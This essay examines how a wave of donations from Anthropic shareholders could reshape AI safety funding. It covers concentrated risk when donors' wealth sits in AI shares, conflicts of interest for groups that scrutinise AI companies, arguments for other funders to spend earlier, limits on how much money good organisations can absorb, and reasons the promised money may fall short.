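The effective number of funders counts two donors as separate even when both will run short of money at the same time. This is likely if their wealth is in AI companies.

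Suppose a field receives $2 billion a year, and $1.2 billion comes from donors who give away a fixed percentage of their AI shares. If those shares lose half their value, the field loses $600 million, or 30% of its budget. The other funders then face many more applications at once, as they did after the FTX collapse.

Some existing funders have the same exposure. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson's statement cited by KSL. The nonprofit still has more to give when Anthropic does well. The couple have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell how much of the field's future funding depends on those shares.

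Foundations outside effective altruism have invested too. In Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024), leaders of the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network said they had acquired Anthropic shares with partners at the Nathan Cummings Foundation. They saw this as a way to favor companies that take the public interest seriously. A foundation can have a financial interest in an AI company and also fund public scrutiny of AI. Ford, for example, supports the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigned against facial recognition at the US tax agency.

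If AI develops faster than expected and the companies' profits rise, donors who hold AI shares will have more money when safety work may be most urgent. But a serious accident, or a law that slows the companies down, could give safety groups more work while reducing their donors' wealth.

### Who can pay the companies' critics?

Some safety groups test AI companies' systems or campaign for laws that would limit them. These groups' donors may have wealth that depends on the same companies.

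Anthropic's ownership rules strengthen this conflict. The co-founders' jointly owned company directs a single share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. They could therefore give away 80% of their wealth and still control Anthropic. A group that took their money would be funded by people who run a company it may need to criticize.

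The personal ties are also close. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led work on the company's revised safety policy, which recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. Transformer reports that he also noted a difficulty, since Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the groups best placed to do these reviews.

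Groups have responded in different ways:

- METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It says its practice is usually stricter than this.
- Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies.
- The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI have not published policies on gifts from these companies' employees.

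A group that refuses AI money can still benefit from it. Suppose a funder with no AI shares gives $5 million each to a research group and a watchdog that refuses AI money. Anthropic employees then give the research group $5 million. The funder can offset this gift in full by moving its own $5 million from the research group to the watchdog, which then has $10 million without breaking its policy. But if the employees stop giving, the funder may move that money back and the watchdog could lose half its budget, so it still depends indirectly on Anthropic's employees.

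This lets funders without AI shares leave ordinary technical research to the new donors and put more money into groups that shouldn't accept donations from AI companies' staff. The benefit is largest for groups that the new donors probably wouldn't support anyway. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to pause AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient may instead have judged the project to be weak or harmful, but outsiders would find the refusal easier to trust if the funder had no stake in AI companies.

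Conflicts of interest can also affect groups that never change their findings. One commenter quoted by Transformer warned that critics could describe any group with such donors as part of Anthropic's lobbying effort. Transformer has its own interest in this question, because Coefficient is its main funder and its publisher refuses gifts from AI companies' staff.

### Why should other funders spend more now?

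Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new diseases, argued in December 2025 that a coming wave of donations makes earlier donations more valuable. If a group will have $1 million this year and $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 10% but next year's by only 1%. Extra money this year could also pay for the managers and systems the group needs to use the later money well.

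A large funder can apply the same reasoning. Suppose it has $200 million for a cause and plans to spend half in each of two years. It then learns that new donors will give $300 million in the second year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total if the funder keeps its plan | $100 million | $400 million |
| Total if it spends everything in year 1 | $200 million | $300 million |

Spending the money earlier makes funding more even across the two years. Because the new donors give $300 million in year 2, the large funder gives $100 million less that year and $100 million more in year 1. The offset rate looks like one third in year 2 alone, but it is 0 over both years because the large funder still spends $200 million in total.

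Coefficient appears to have done something similar in global health. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. KSL says this decision reflected an expectation of "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Berger also said Coefficient wanted to spend faster in response to such trends.

The new money might never come. In the example, the cause would then have $200 million in the first year and nothing in the second, and groups that had hired staff would have to lay them off. A funder might therefore move only part of its budget forward.

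Individual shareholders have a reason to delay selling and donating. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion at the time of the 2025 buyback to about $1.5 trillion at the IPO. The rise per share was smaller because the company issued new shares in between, but someone who sold and donated in 2025 still gave up a large gain, even if charities could have made better use of the money then. Shareholders can't assume that the next year will bring a similar gain.

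### Will good organizations become scarcer than money?

At the average size of Coefficient's technical safety grants in 2025, another $1.85 billion a year would fund about 2,400 more grants, nearly 12 times as many as that program made that year. Donors could make larger grants instead, but existing groups can hire only a limited number of good researchers at once. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which connects donors with scientific projects, says "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

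Charities in other fields have begun to prepare. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households through mobile phones, has secured investment to supply many more phones, because recipients without one can't receive the money. AI safety groups need experienced managers, people who can supervise new researchers, and projects that are still worth doing at a larger scale, so they can't solve their problem by buying equipment in advance.

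If good groups were scarce, several wealthy donors would compete to support each established group, so the offset rate on a small grant to that group would be close to 1. The small fund's dollar would then do about as much good as a dollar spent on the marginal grant, which would get worse as donors ran out of better options.

Helping a new group start would be worth more, because it would give the large donors something better to fund later. Coefficient's $250,000 for the student project that became MATS had this effect. A small fund could also pay for an experienced researcher to spend six months planning an organization before asking anyone for millions. The fund would need to accept that most such attempts would fail.

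Even then, money could remain scarce for some work. New donors may concentrate on research that suits their interests, while groups that refuse AI money or want to slow the companies down still struggle to pay salaries. Total funding for the field would not show this difference.

### Why might much less money arrive?

Rich founders often take decades to give their money away. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that many very rich people give modestly or not at all in the early years. They are busy, and choosing among thousands of requests is hard. Moskovitz is an exception, since he and Tuna started Good Ventures while he was still building his career. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, expects AI employees to give sooner because they see the technology's effects every day, but his company benefits if they open accounts.

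The money may also go to other causes. Anthropic's first large commitments in 2026 included $200 million for economic policy research and $150 million for an early-career fellowship program. One co-founder plans to give to a children's savings program. The OpenAI nonprofit's $50 million call for applications in 2025 covered AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity. Employees who follow GiveWell's advice will mostly fund malaria prevention and similar work.

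Others will give to politics. Anthropic donated $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety regulation, and its employees had given $401,250 to four such candidates by March 2026. These gifts may advance the same aims as AI safety charities do, but they don't pay for research. Anthropic has ruled out using its Public Benefit Fund's shares for political giving.

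Finally, people may break their promises. Many billionaires have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of their wealth, and critics say that most have yet to follow through. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks few technology executives have given away nearly everything. But Leif Wenar, a philosopher who is otherwise very critical of effective altruism, expects Anthropic's employees to keep most of their promises. Anthropic has also reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026, which is stronger evidence than a public statement, though employees must give their own shares first.

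Because these uncertainties compound, the possible gain varies widely. If the co-founders gave away 5% of their $112 billion each year and a fifth of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $1.12 billion a year. Coefficient's share of funding would fall to about 34% if everyone else gave what Manifund expects for 2026. If the share price halved and only a tenth of the gifts went to AI safety, the gain would be $280 million a year, and Coefficient would still supply 47%. Because of the lock-up, the co-founders are unlikely to give on either scale before late 2027.
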